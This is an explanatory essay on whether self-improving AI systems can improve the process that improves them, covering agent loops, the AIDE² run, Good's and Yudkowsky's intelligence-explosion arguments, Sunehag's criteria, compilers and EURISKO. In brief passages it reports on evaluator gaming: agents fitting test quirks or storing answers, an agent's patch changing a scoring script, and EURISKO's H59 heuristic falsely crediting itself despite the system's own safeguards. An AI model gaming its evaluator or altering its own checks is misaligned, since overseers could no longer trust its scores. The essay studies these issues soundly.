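# Whether self-improving AI can improve the process that improves it

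## The parts of a self-improvement loop

Self-improving artificial intelligence is software that helps improve itself or its own output. The idea began as speculation in the early decades of computing and is now a common engineering practice. Programs built on large language models rewrite prompts, code and other such programs, test the rewrites and keep those that score well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on the subject. Its main search found fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

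Most self-improving AI systems run a simple loop in which they change something, test it, and keep the change if the result is better. People disagree about whether these gains also improve whatever makes the changes, which would make each round easier than the last. The answer depends on which part of the loop improved.

### Model, harness and agent

The base model is a trained language model. Training has set its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a text. On its own it takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file, run a program or keep a record of what it tried an hour ago. The harness is the code around the model that supplies all this. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide a harness into four components:

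- context and state, which decides what the model gets to read at each step;
- agent control, which decides when to plan, retry, hand over or stop;
- the action interface, which turns the model's text into commands and file edits;
- verification and recovery, which runs tests before the work counts as finished.

A model and its harness together make an agent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. Changing the weights requires training, which is slow and expensive but has lasting effects across many tasks. Changing the harness only requires editing code, and edits are easy to undo. This is a large part of why so many experiments leave the weights unchanged.

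The harness also matters more than one might expect. Shah and Kathrotia report that when the same model runs in different harnesses, the cost per solved task can vary tenfold. They also find that typical failures, such as quitting before testing or repeating a command that has already failed, depend more on the harness than on the model family.

### One round with a sorting program

The following example and its numbers are invented, but its central change copies one from a real experiment. A firm has a program that takes ten seconds to sort a large file of whole numbers. The task is to make the program faster. An agent receives the program, some sample files to time it on, and a budget of five dollars for model fees and computer time.

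The inner loop is the agent's own cycle of work. The agent picks a version of the program, asks the model for a change, times the changed version on the sample files and picks again, until the money runs out. Its harness includes a search strategy, the rule for choosing which version to work on next. Here the strategy is greedy, which means the agent always picks the fastest version so far. Early on, the agent swaps in quicksort, a standard method that compares numbers with one another, and the time falls to five seconds. Nearly all the later changes are small improvements to quicksort. The agent also drafts a radix sort, which sorts numbers digit by digit without comparing them, but this first draft is clumsy and takes six seconds, so under the greedy rule the agent never returns to it. The agent hands in a quicksort that takes four seconds.

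The outer loop is the cycle in which an improver changes the agent. In this example, the improver is a second agent with its own model and harness. It reads the first agent's code and the log of its attempts. Almost every version in the log descends from a single draft, so the improver rewrites the search strategy without editing the sorting program itself. The new rule groups the attempts into families and chooses a family based on its results so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time it picks that family. Computer scientists call this a bandit policy.

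To test the new agent, the evaluator gives it the original ten-second program and the same five-dollar budget. This time the agent spends a second and third turn on radix sort and submits a version built on it. The evaluator times that version on files the agent had not used and measures 2.5 seconds, against 4.2 for the old agent's quicksort on the same files. The selection rule is to keep the new agent if its program is faster, so the new agent replaces the old one and the next round starts from it. If its program had taken 4.5 seconds, the evaluator would have kept the old agent.

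The budget is fixed because the improver could otherwise "improve" the agent by letting it spend fifty dollars. The evaluator uses files other than the samples, since an agent tested on the samples could submit a program that fits their quirks or, in the extreme case, one that stores the sorted answers. In this loop, "better" means only what the evaluator measures, and Chen and colleagues include this dependence on the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement.

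### The same parts in a real run

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop of this kind built at the company Weco AI. The agent being improved began as a stripped-down program that edits code to raise a score. Its tasks involved training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for contest-style puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The improver was a related agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years for commercial use.

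The agent could see a public score while it worked on each task. After spending a fixed number of dollars, it chose one solution to return, and the evaluator scored that solution on private data. The agent's grade was the average of its private scores r₁ to r_T on the T tasks, g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T. The selection rule kept whichever agent had the highest grade so far.

In eight days the improver made 99 proposals, of which seven met the acceptance rule. The grade of the best agent rose from 0.703 to 0.778. One change, which is also used in the sorting example, replaced greedy search with a bandit policy that chose among five drafting styles, with labels such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". Another replaced the full history in every prompt with a short summary. This made prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks, which can allow more attempts within a dollar budget.

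A rising grade is weak evidence by itself, because the rule chose changes by that same grade and some may have scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues point out that a single false acceptance can misdirect all later rounds. They therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the changes. The final agent, from step 85, matched or beat the engineers' commercial agent on all four, but the agent accepted at step 47 did better than the final one on two of them. Two further runs of the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

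So the loop improved the agent. The table sets out what it could and could not alter on the way.

| Part | Sorting example | Run by Srikanth and colleagues | Open to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Speed up one program | Three families of research tasks | No |
| Agent's harness | Search strategy | Search strategy, memory, choice of solution to return | Yes |
| Base models | One for each agent | Gemini 3 Flash in the agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the improver | No |
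| Improver | A second agent | The engineers' commercial agent | No |
| Evaluator | Timing on unseen files | Average score on private data | No, with one exception |
| Selection rule | Keep the faster | Keep the highest grade so far | No |
| Budget | Five dollars | Fixed dollar sum for each task | No |

The exception is small, but it shows that such a boundary can fail. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on all the test cases if a single one failed. The final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The patch repaired the measurement without inflating it, but code from the editable side of the table still affected how the evaluator worked.

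The set of parts that a system may alter is usually called its write access, and builders set different limits on it. Shah and Kathrotia treat three decisions as basic to any design: who proposes the edits, what the edits may change, and where the evaluator is located. On the third, they insist that grading scripts and logs belong in read-only storage outside the agent's reach.

Selection rules differ as well. Shah and Kathrotia accept a new harness only if the altered code runs and results on held-out tasks do not get worse. *RSIV-Harness* (2026), which describes a loop for software that draws charts from conversation, has a looser rule under which a revision that scores slightly below the best so far can still become the current one. When a revision fails, the system withdraws it and records why it failed. The training tasks and validation set stay the same from round to round, so that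 a change in the score reflects a change in the harness.

### Good's argument and the step it takes for granted

The expectation that such loops might run away is much older than the loops. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (People who quote the passage often drop the proviso.)

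By Good's definition, the first machine is a better designer than any human, but it doesn't follow that the second machine is a better designer than the first. For the chain to continue, each machine must be a better designer than the one before it, and the margins must not shrink to nothing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

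Chalmers, who thinks the argument deserves to be taken seriously, lists ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish. If one generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent and the one after 2.5 per cent, and gains keep halving, the total gain will level off at about 21 per cent. Or a more intelligent system may be no better at designing systems.

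He also shows that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It needs some capacity for which having more of it proportionately increases the ability to build systems that have it. One of his candidates is programming ability, which makes the argument relevant to the loops above, where the agents are programs that write programs.

### Did anything improve the improver?

In the sorting example, the agent got better at speeding up programs, but the improver that rewrote it did not change. The new agent could take over the improver's job, which would make it a returned improver. It might do well, because looking for a better agent is also a search, and a strategy of pursuing several approaches at once could help there too. The switch might equally make no difference. An attempt at a sorting program costs cents and takes seconds, while an attempt at a new agent can take hours,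 and a strategy that suits many quick, cheap attempts may not suit a few slow ones.

The AIDE² run has the same gap, which is visible in its notation. Srikanth and colleagues use one formula for both loops. In the inner loop, the agent reads earlier programs with their scores and writes the next program; in the outer loop, the improver reads earlier agents with their grades and writes the next agent. The agents are numbered by step, from a₀ to a₉₉, but the improver has no step number because it is the same at every step. It was not replaced even after the agents it was rewriting had overtaken it. On the tasks used for selection, the improver, a commercial agent, earned a grade of 0.749, and the best agent it produced earned 0.778. In a separate trial, Srikanth and colleagues did use the step-47 agent as the improver, with three runs on each side of the comparison, and they call the result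 inconclusive.

The word "recursive" in a paper's title does not show that its method improves the improver. The method in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) is recursive in that each new version of a harness draws on feedback about earlier versions, but a separate optimiser writes every version and the update step changes only the harness. Ren and colleagues describe an agent that can edit its own stored editing routines, so the improver can evolve along with the system it improves. Exact criteria for recursion must distinguish these two arrangements. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) state, as a minimum, that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. Their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, has not been peer reviewed and shares its title with the one by Chen and colleagues.

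Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether a loop's gains also improve the improver. If the improver never changes, the loop resembles a laboratory with a fixed staff. It may produce a great deal, but its pace depends on how many flaws remain to be found and how much money is spent finding them. If the gains do improve the improver, past pace may be a poor guide to future pace, and how poor depends on how much the improver gains.

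*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the return on improvements put back into the work of improving to the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. A value below one means a "fizzle", in which each gain leads to a smaller one and progress stalls. A value slightly above one means steady exponential growth, like that of the world economy. A value well above one, with quick returns, means the explosion that Good expected. Growth models try to estimate this return. The grades from AIDE² cannot provide an estimate, because a fixed improver with many flaws to repair would have produced the same rising curve.

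## When self-improvement counts as recursive

Researchers use "recursive self-improvement" for at least four claims. The weakest is that a loop keeps making its product better, and the AIDE² run supports that much. The strongest is that progress keeps getting faster. The other two, which are about the improver, fall in between. Writers often cite evidence for one claim in support of another.

### Four claims

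Suppose an improver works on an agent in one-week rounds with the same budget each time, and the agent takes a held-out test, scored out of 100, after each round. The numbers that follow are invented.

Product improvement means the versions the loop keeps score higher on the test over time. An improver that never changes can produce this. The agent might gain 8 points in the first week, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, as the easy flaws run out.

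Improver gain means that a later improver improves the same starting agent more than an earlier one did, on the same budget. Suppose the engineers take the agent from the end of week one, give it the original agent to work on, and see it add 10 points where the old improver added 8. This better improver may still be of no use to them. If it is better only at finding crude flaws, and those were already fixed in week one, then in weeks two and three it will add the same 4 and 2 points that the old improver would have added.

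Gains compound when they improve the improver enough that later rounds yield more than the old improver would have achieved from the same starting point. Suppose the old improver adds 8 points in week one, and the new one adds 5 in week two and 3 in week three, where the old one would have added 4 and 2. The gains are compounding, but progress still slows because the remaining flaws get harder to find faster than the improver gets better at finding them.

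Acceleration means that progress per unit of time rises from round to round, say from 8 points to 10 to 13. If nobody adds anything from outside, acceleration requires more of the improver than compounding does, because the improver has to get better faster than the work gets harder. But people often do. A firm that doubles the number of machines it rents every week can accelerate even if its improver never changes. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes a similar point about whole societies: progress can accelerate because more people work in parallel and share their methods, even while each comparable advance takes more work than the last.

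Most papers that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement do not claim a better improver. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 such papers. The strongest claim was a better product in 36 of them, gains that build up over rounds in 28, and a better improver in 26. (The paper uses "compounding" more strictly than this report does, only for improver gains that themselves keep growing.) A language model read the papers first, and its codes matched the final ones on 81 per cent of items in a random sample of 30, so the counts are approximate.

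### Performance and the capacity to improve

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement, in texts of 2001 and 2007, as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at tasks. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky discussed the idea under the heading of "seed AI", an AI built to grow mainly by improving itself.

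Yudkowsky contrasted self-improving AI with human beings. Writing and science have made people better at discovery, but the human brain has changed little in ten thousand years. In a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky (2002), *Re: Seed AI milestones*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the brain as a self-modifying system whose low-level learning algorithms stay fixed. An AI that could rewrite its own code need not have such a fixed layer. Yudkowsky wrote around 2006 that as such an AI became smarter, it would also become better at writing the cognitive functions of an AI, including its own.

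In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about recursive self-improvement with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. A later book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collects the posts. Yudkowsky first separated the thing being optimised from the structure that optimises it. He titled one post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", after Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory used its own computer tools to build better ones.

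In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, he also predicted that if a process is good at developing other processes and someone turns it on itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway. He considered progress at anything like a human pace wildly unlikely. In his later reactor comparison, a human pace needs a return that stays just above one, and he saw no reason for a process turned on itself to settle there.

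The definition requires improver gain, while the prediction depends on how large the gains are and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *recursive self improvement* conflates them by claiming that if an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, each step will yield exponentially more than the one before. The weeks of 8, 5 and 3 points are a counterexample, because that improver got better at improving and each step still yielded less.

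### Two conditions and a bound

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, turns the distinction into a formal criterion by counting the work a system needs to produce a better system. Work can be any resource measured in a fixed unit, such as steps of computation. An input bound limits how much information anyone may give the system for this task, because a good enough hint can replace a great deal of search. The quantity w(r, q) is the least work a system r needs, within the input bound, to produce a successor that improves on r by a gain level q.

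A round in which r₀ produces r₁ shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

1. r₀ helped to produce r₁, in the sense that changing some part of r₀ would have changed how r₁ came about.
2. r₁ can make a comparable further improvement with less work than r₀ needed, so that w(r₁, q) < w(r₀, q), or it can make a larger improvement than r₀ could with the same work and information.

Sunehag calls a process recursive improvement when such rounds form a chain, with the same evaluator and the same rule for counting work throughout.

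The evaluator has to measure each improvement against the system that made it. An agent that already scores 77 can reach 78 with little effort, but this doesn't show whether it could add another 8 points.

If work comes in whole steps, a series of recursive gains can't continue forever by making improvements of the same size in fewer steps. Suppose r₀ needs 5 steps to make an improvement of size q. Each successor must need at least one step fewer than its producer, and no successful run takes fewer than one step. The longest possible series is therefore 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which contains four reductions. If each successor halves the work, a series that starts at 8 steps goes to 4, 2, and 1, ending after three reductions. In general, a producer that needs w steps allows at most w − 1 successive reductions at a fixed gain level and input bound. To continue, the series must move to a different gain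 level, take in more information, or deliver larger improvements for the same work. For a real system, w may run to billions, so the bound is loose in practice.

Sunehag works through a complete, simple example of recursive self-improvement. A catalogue lists the sixteen four-digit binary words in a jumbled order, and a program has to find the position of 0000. It splits the sixteen entries by their first digit, splits the eight that begin with 0 by their second digit, and continues until only 0000 is left. It keeps the groups it sets aside, so when the next request is for 1000, it can start from the eight entries that begin with 1. Requests for 1100 and 1110 follow.

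Each round of search makes two more words quick to find, so the gain stays the same, but the number of instructions needed falls from 735 to 598, 525 and 484. If someone undoes the first split that a round made, the next round needs as many instructions as that round did. So later rounds need fewer instructions because of the index that the program built for itself.

The program shows positive recursive gain three times in a row, and its improvement accelerates when measured in words per instruction. But 459 of the instructions in each round are overhead that the index cannot reduce, and the series ends with the fourth request. So a process can meet the criterion and still be small, finite and close to exhausted.

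### The fork comparison

Experiments on an AI agent and its improver need one further control. Sunehag's second condition compares r₁ improving itself with r₀ improving itself, so the two cases have different starting points. r₁ may find its next gain easily only because it has flaws that any improver could fix. To attribute the gain to the improver, an experimenter has to use the same starting point in both cases.

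In a fork comparison, the experimenter makes two copies of one starting agent. The old improver works on one copy and the new improver on the other, with the same budget, tasks and rule for keeping changes. The experimenter then scores both results on a held-out test, and repeats the procedure several times because single runs vary. If g(s, I) is the average gain that improver I makes from starting agent s, the comparison estimates g(s, new) − g(s, old).

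Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test. Srikanth and colleagues call their version an ignition test. This was the inconclusive trial of the step-47 agent as improver, in which both improvers started from the same agent and ran for 50 steps.

The starting agents have to be identical, because two agents with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng disqualified one comparison because the newer arm carried pieces of earlier solutions into the new tasks. Of the 26 papers that claim a better improver, they found that 23 made some related comparison and 4 used identical starting points and matched budgets. One of those four describes a system called MetaRSI, whose updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original.

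Seven more papers compare a run in which the improver can change with a run in which it stays frozen. This shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over the whole run. It does not isolate the improver's contribution, because after a few rounds the improvers in the two runs are working on different agents.

Even a clean fork comparison does not show that Sunehag's first condition is met, because engineers might have built the better improver by hand. To address this, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes that the updated improver revise itself twice, once with the knowledge it has gathered from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. The revision that drew on the knowledge must outperform both the other revision and the improver it came from.

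### Why a rising curve is not enough

Selection alone can push a score curve upwards. Suppose a loop scores a starting agent and then 99 proposals, none of which is really better, and keeps every proposal that beats the best score so far. Because each score is partly luck, the second has a one in two chance of being the highest yet, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. On average the loop will accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 proposals, or about 4.2. If the noise is normally distributed, the reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise, while the true gain is zero.

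Chen, Zhu and Zheng assume in this calculation that the errors are independent, but in real loops they usually are not. Their figure is still a useful comparison for the seven acceptances among 99 proposals in the AIDE² run. Luck could produce a count like that, so the claim that the agent improved depends on the fresh benchmarks.

Fresh tests account for luck, but neither they nor more runs of the same kind solve a second problem. In an ordinary run, the agent and the improver change together, so each improver works only on the agent from its own round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero.

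| Agent to be improved | Gain with earlier improver | Gain with later improver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 (not observed) |
| B | 0.8 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

B is easier to improve than A, whichever improver does the work, so the rise in the run's recorded gains from 0.1 to 0.8 doesn't show a leap in the improver's ability. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove more generally that if the agent's state determines which improver is in use, a world in which the improver makes no difference would produce exactly the same records. Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better. In the weeks with gains of 8, 5 and 3 points, the curve flattens even though the new improver outperforms the old one every time. A fork comparison fills in one of the missing cells in the table.

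### Hard cases

Running a fixed improver for a month instead of a week will usually give a better product. Sunehag calls success achieved through extra work "grind", and the level of performance a system can reach at each amount of work "grasp". The three extra weeks do not change the improver's grasp, but the longer run is a useful baseline. If an improver that rewrites itself cannot beat a fixed one that uses the same total computing, the rewriting was not worth the computing it used. Only 33 of the 90 papers in the audit include a baseline given the same amount of computing.

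An agent that edits only its prompt is harder to classify, because its model's weights stay the same. The classification depends on which step the prompt controls. For example, a program might write stories, have a model criticise them and revise its writing instructions every night. The stories may get better, but the revision process stays the same, so this is product improvement. If the prompt also contains the instructions for revising, each edit changes the improver and the loop could be recursive. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is produced. This test is too broad, because an edit can make the reviser worse. A fork comparison would still be needed to show that the new reviser is better.

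A model that helps to train its successor never rewrites itself at all, and Sunehag's conditions do not require it to. They require that the old model made a difference to how the new one came about, and that the new one is better at the job of producing a successor. Suppose a model writes practice problems for a new model, which then answers customers' questions better but writes no better practice problems and contributes nothing else to training. The old model helped, so the first condition holds, but the second fails. (A compiler that translates its own source code raises the same question in miniature.)

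People take part in most of this work. Sunehag treats the researchers as part of the system and counts their hours separately from the machines'. Suppose one improvement takes 100 researcher-hours and 1,000 machine-hours, and the next comparable one takes 40 and 5,000. If the researchers supply 10 hours a day, the machines supply 1,000, and both can work at the same time, the first improvement takes ten days and the next takes five. The second improvement therefore took half the time and less human work, but five times as much machine work. A claim of recursive gain means little unless it specifies which resource each improvement now uses less of.

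### What the "self" is

Some critics object first to the word "self" in "recursive self-improvement". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self is supposed to be. He responds to a line in the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, that every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. Salvaggio argues that something has to generate that signal and something has to change it, and he thinks today's models cannot generate signals of equal quality across the layers of their own architecture. If people write the tests and decide when to replace them, the system that improves includes those people.

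Others use a narrower definition and count only the model's weights as the self. On their view, an agent that rewrites its prompt or harness is practising a skill, and the model itself has not improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 papers. In 52 of them, the part that changes belongs to the system running the loop. In 25 it is a component that the system later uses, and in 13 it is a separate target, which is hard to call a self under any definition.

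*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes the more radical claim that no loop creates capability and every gain is imported. On this view, a loop can only redistribute and internalise what the system can already do, so a result should include separate numbers for what the loop amplified and what it brought in from outside. Reporting both would be good practice, but the general law is less restrictive than it sounds. Sunehag's catalogue program had the whole catalogue from the start, so it arguably only redistributed, yet it cut the resources needed for a round by a third.

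Sunehag leaves the choice of boundary open but insists on fixing it before any comparison. If the boundary includes only the model, a prompt from the surrounding harness is outside help and counts against the input bound. If it also includes the harness, writing that prompt is part of the system's own work. Either choice can give a sound result, but moving the boundary between two measurements can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. This could happen if a laboratory counted its reviewers' hours for one generation of a model but not for the next.

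The choice of boundary determines how much of a gain is attributed to the machine, but not how soon the next generation arrives. Each designer in Good's chain could be a whole laboratory or a single program.

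## Early cases: compilers, EURISKO and self-trained optimisers

People were setting programs to work on themselves long before language models existed. A compiler can translate its own source code, and EURISKO, a discovery program from around 1980, edited its own rules. In 2020 and 2021, a group at Google used learned optimisers, which are neural networks that train other networks, to train new learned optimisers. In all three cases, the improved program was then used to make further improvements.

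### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the machine code faster, for instance by moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. A compiler written in the language it translates can translate itself, which programmers call bootstrapping. Hart and Levin described a LISP compiler built this way at MIT in 1962.

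Suppose a programmer writes the source code of a new optimising compiler, and the only compiler available is an old one that does not optimise. The running times below are invented.

1. The old compiler translates the new source into build A. Build A contains the new optimising method, but nothing has optimised build A itself, so it turns out fast programs slowly. It needs 60 seconds to translate the compiler's source.
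2. Build A translates the same source into build B. Build B does exactly what build A does, but it runs faster because build A optimised it. It needs 24 seconds.
3. Build B translates the source into build C. Build C matches build B byte for byte and also needs 24 seconds, as will every build after it.

If build A can cut a payroll program's running time from ten seconds to four, build B also cuts it to four. The only difference is that build B finishes compiling the program sooner.

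To see why the gain stops, call the source S and let f be the translation that S describes. Builds A and B run at different speeds, but both carry out f. Build B is what A produces from S, which is f(S). Build C is what B produces from S, which is f(S) again. The optimising method is written down in S, and no step changed S. (This assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers use the match between B and C as a check, since a difference usually means something is broken.)

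Build B is a returned improver, and on other people's programs it does the same work in 40 per cent of the time. But it fails Sunehag's second condition for recursive gain, because it can't produce a successor better than itself, whatever resources it is given.

### Chiang's argument and the replies to it

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which The New Yorker published in March 2021. A compiler that compiles itself improves once, and compiling itself again only reproduces it. Chiang pointed out that human programmers made the large improvements in compilers since the 1960s. He granted that compilers are very different from AI programs, but thought them a useful precedent because they are programs that generate other programs and often have to make them efficient.

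Chiang thought that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, but not in individual minds. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to his essay, accepts this and most of his other arguments, but rejects one assumption that its writer thinks undermines the whole essay. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* is less friendly and attributes his argument to a layman's understanding of the field.

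Yudkowsky, who does expect an explosion, had reached the same conclusion about compilers in 2008. In the blog post *recursion magic* he argued that an optimising compiler has to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so optimising itself cannot make it better at optimising. He made an exception for compilers that have more optimisations available than time to try them. If such a compiler speeds itself up, it can try more of them in the same time, and the next build will differ from the last.

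Yudkowsky thought this would achieve little. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and the optimisation it achieves is proportional to the work it does. With 20 per cent more work done, the next build is 24 per cent faster than the original. The following build is 24.8 per cent faster, and the gains level off at 25 per cent. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so the return is 0.2, well below the 1 needed for a chain reaction.

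Chiang and Yudkowsky agree about compilers but disagree about what compilers imply for AI. I think Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point.

The proof that the gain stops assumes that S stays the same, so it doesn't apply to a program that can rewrite S. A compiler can't propose a new S. It also has to preserve what a program does, whereas a better optimising method changes what the compiler itself does. The compiler case therefore sets a limit on systems that can only make themselves faster, but leaves open what happens when a system can give itself a new method. People wrote every better optimiser, but nobody had built compilers to write one.

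Being able to rewrite its own source doesn't guarantee a program much either, because it still has to find something better to write. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares designing machines to chess, where exponential increases in a machine's power bring only linear improvements in play. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after time T it has grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Unlike the compiler, which stops improving, such a system would keep improving, but without an intelligence explosion.

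Self-improvement also depends on how much of each gain goes into further improvement. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave the example of office workers with better computer tools. If they all had to spend their time making still better tools, a 10 per cent rise in productivity might be enough for a chain reaction like the one in a nuclear reactor. But people in an economy, unlike neutrons, can choose to spend the gain on something else.

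### EURISKO's rules for changing rules

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM changed short pieces of LISP code that defined known concepts, then examined what the altered code described. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined which changes it tried and which results it pursued. AM arrived at prime numbers this way, but its discoveries then tapered off. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that this happened because AM kept opening up new fields but could not discover powerful new heuristics for them.

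Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as it explored other fields. The resulting program was EURISKO, which Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983) after six years of work. It stored heuristics in the same format as numbers and spaceships, and the format didn't separate rules for doing mathematics from rules for changing rules. Any heuristic could therefore examine and alter any heuristic, including itself.

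In one episode, EURISKO had often used a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic was to generalise any operation with a long record of success, so EURISKO copied H12 and replaced an "and" in the copy's conditions with an "or". The copy's conditions were met much more often, but it was never truly relevant more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It tried these out, following each one with only some probability, and kept the rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. That rule changed the improver, because it governs later edits to other rules.

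Lenat estimated that testing a new heuristic took about ten times the effort of testing a new concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the heuristic was any good.

### What EURISKO achieved

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to operate the ship.

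The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but EURISKO won again. Most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One of these recommended nearly extreme choices over extreme ones, and EURISKO used it to design a key ship in the new fleet quickly. This is some evidence that what EURISKO learned in one year made it a better designer in the next. However, nobody ran a version without the learned heuristics on the 1982 rules, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

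A simulation of biological evolution comes closer to a comparison. Lenat reported, without giving figures, that the simulated animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when EURISKO's heuristics guided the mutations. For instance, the heuristics changed traits together if those traits had changed together in earlier successes.

EURISKO's results in mathematics were weaker. In about 500 hours it evaluated a thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to mathematics.

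It is also hard to say how much of this was self-improvement. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand before EURISKO could play the war game. During the program's 1,300 hours of computing on the fleets, he checked the results about every twelve hours, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked, which made him part of both the evaluator and the selection rule. He divided the credit for the victory 60 to 40 in his own favour and added that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone.

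### The heuristic that claimed credit

EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth of up to about a thousand, based largely on how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why, so they monitored it and found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.

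This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards in it. Lenat settled on adding a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had made. That heuristic was one of the first eliminated, which solved the problem.

Lenat designed EURISKO so that it could also rewrite its control code, the part that chose what to work on next, but every attempt produced bugs. It did slightly better with smaller edits. It found that one LISP equality test was a faster, narrower version of another and began swapping one for the other in its own code. Most swaps to the narrower test introduced bugs, but a few were real improvements.

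### Why EURISKO stalled

In his 1983 paper, Lenat looked forward to the next tournament and to more work on three-dimensional circuits, where EURISKO had already found useful designs, and he did not describe a stall. But he soon turned to Cyc, a project to record a large body of everyday knowledge, partly because he was frustrated by the work of supplying EURISKO with knowledge of each new domain. Later writers have treated EURISKO as a program that slowed to a halt, and there are several possible explanations for such a slowdown.

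Lenat himself attributed AM's results to the language in which it stored its ideas. Useful mathematical concepts happen to be short in LISP, so a random change to a line or two often gave another useful concept. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes stopped producing anything of value. Random changes worked poorly on heuristics from the start, because some were more than a page of code. To fix this, Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which he called slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of edits began to succeed.

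The program has to keep adding new slots, because new discoveries produce longer descriptions and it needs new slots to shorten them. EURISKO found about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics, and Lenat thought it would eventually work without making progress if the set of slots could not grow. On this account, a self-improving program has to improve the language it uses to describe its ideas as fast as new ideas outgrow that language.

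Haase partly rebuilt both AM and EURISKO at MIT, and gives a related explanation in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He argues that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts to make further discoveries. His clearest example of failure is an AM heuristic that found lists could be treated as the same if they had the same length. This produced a concept that Lenat named "Numbers", which took AM from sets to arithmetic. But the heuristic recognised only a few predetermined relations between lists, and the new concept lacked the structure the heuristic needed to work on, so it could not make another major discovery.

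The heuristic closely resembles the compiler because neither could do anything further with its own output, although the heuristic created something new and the compiler did not. Haase's example comes from AM, however, so it supports his general requirement better than it explains what happened to EURISKO.

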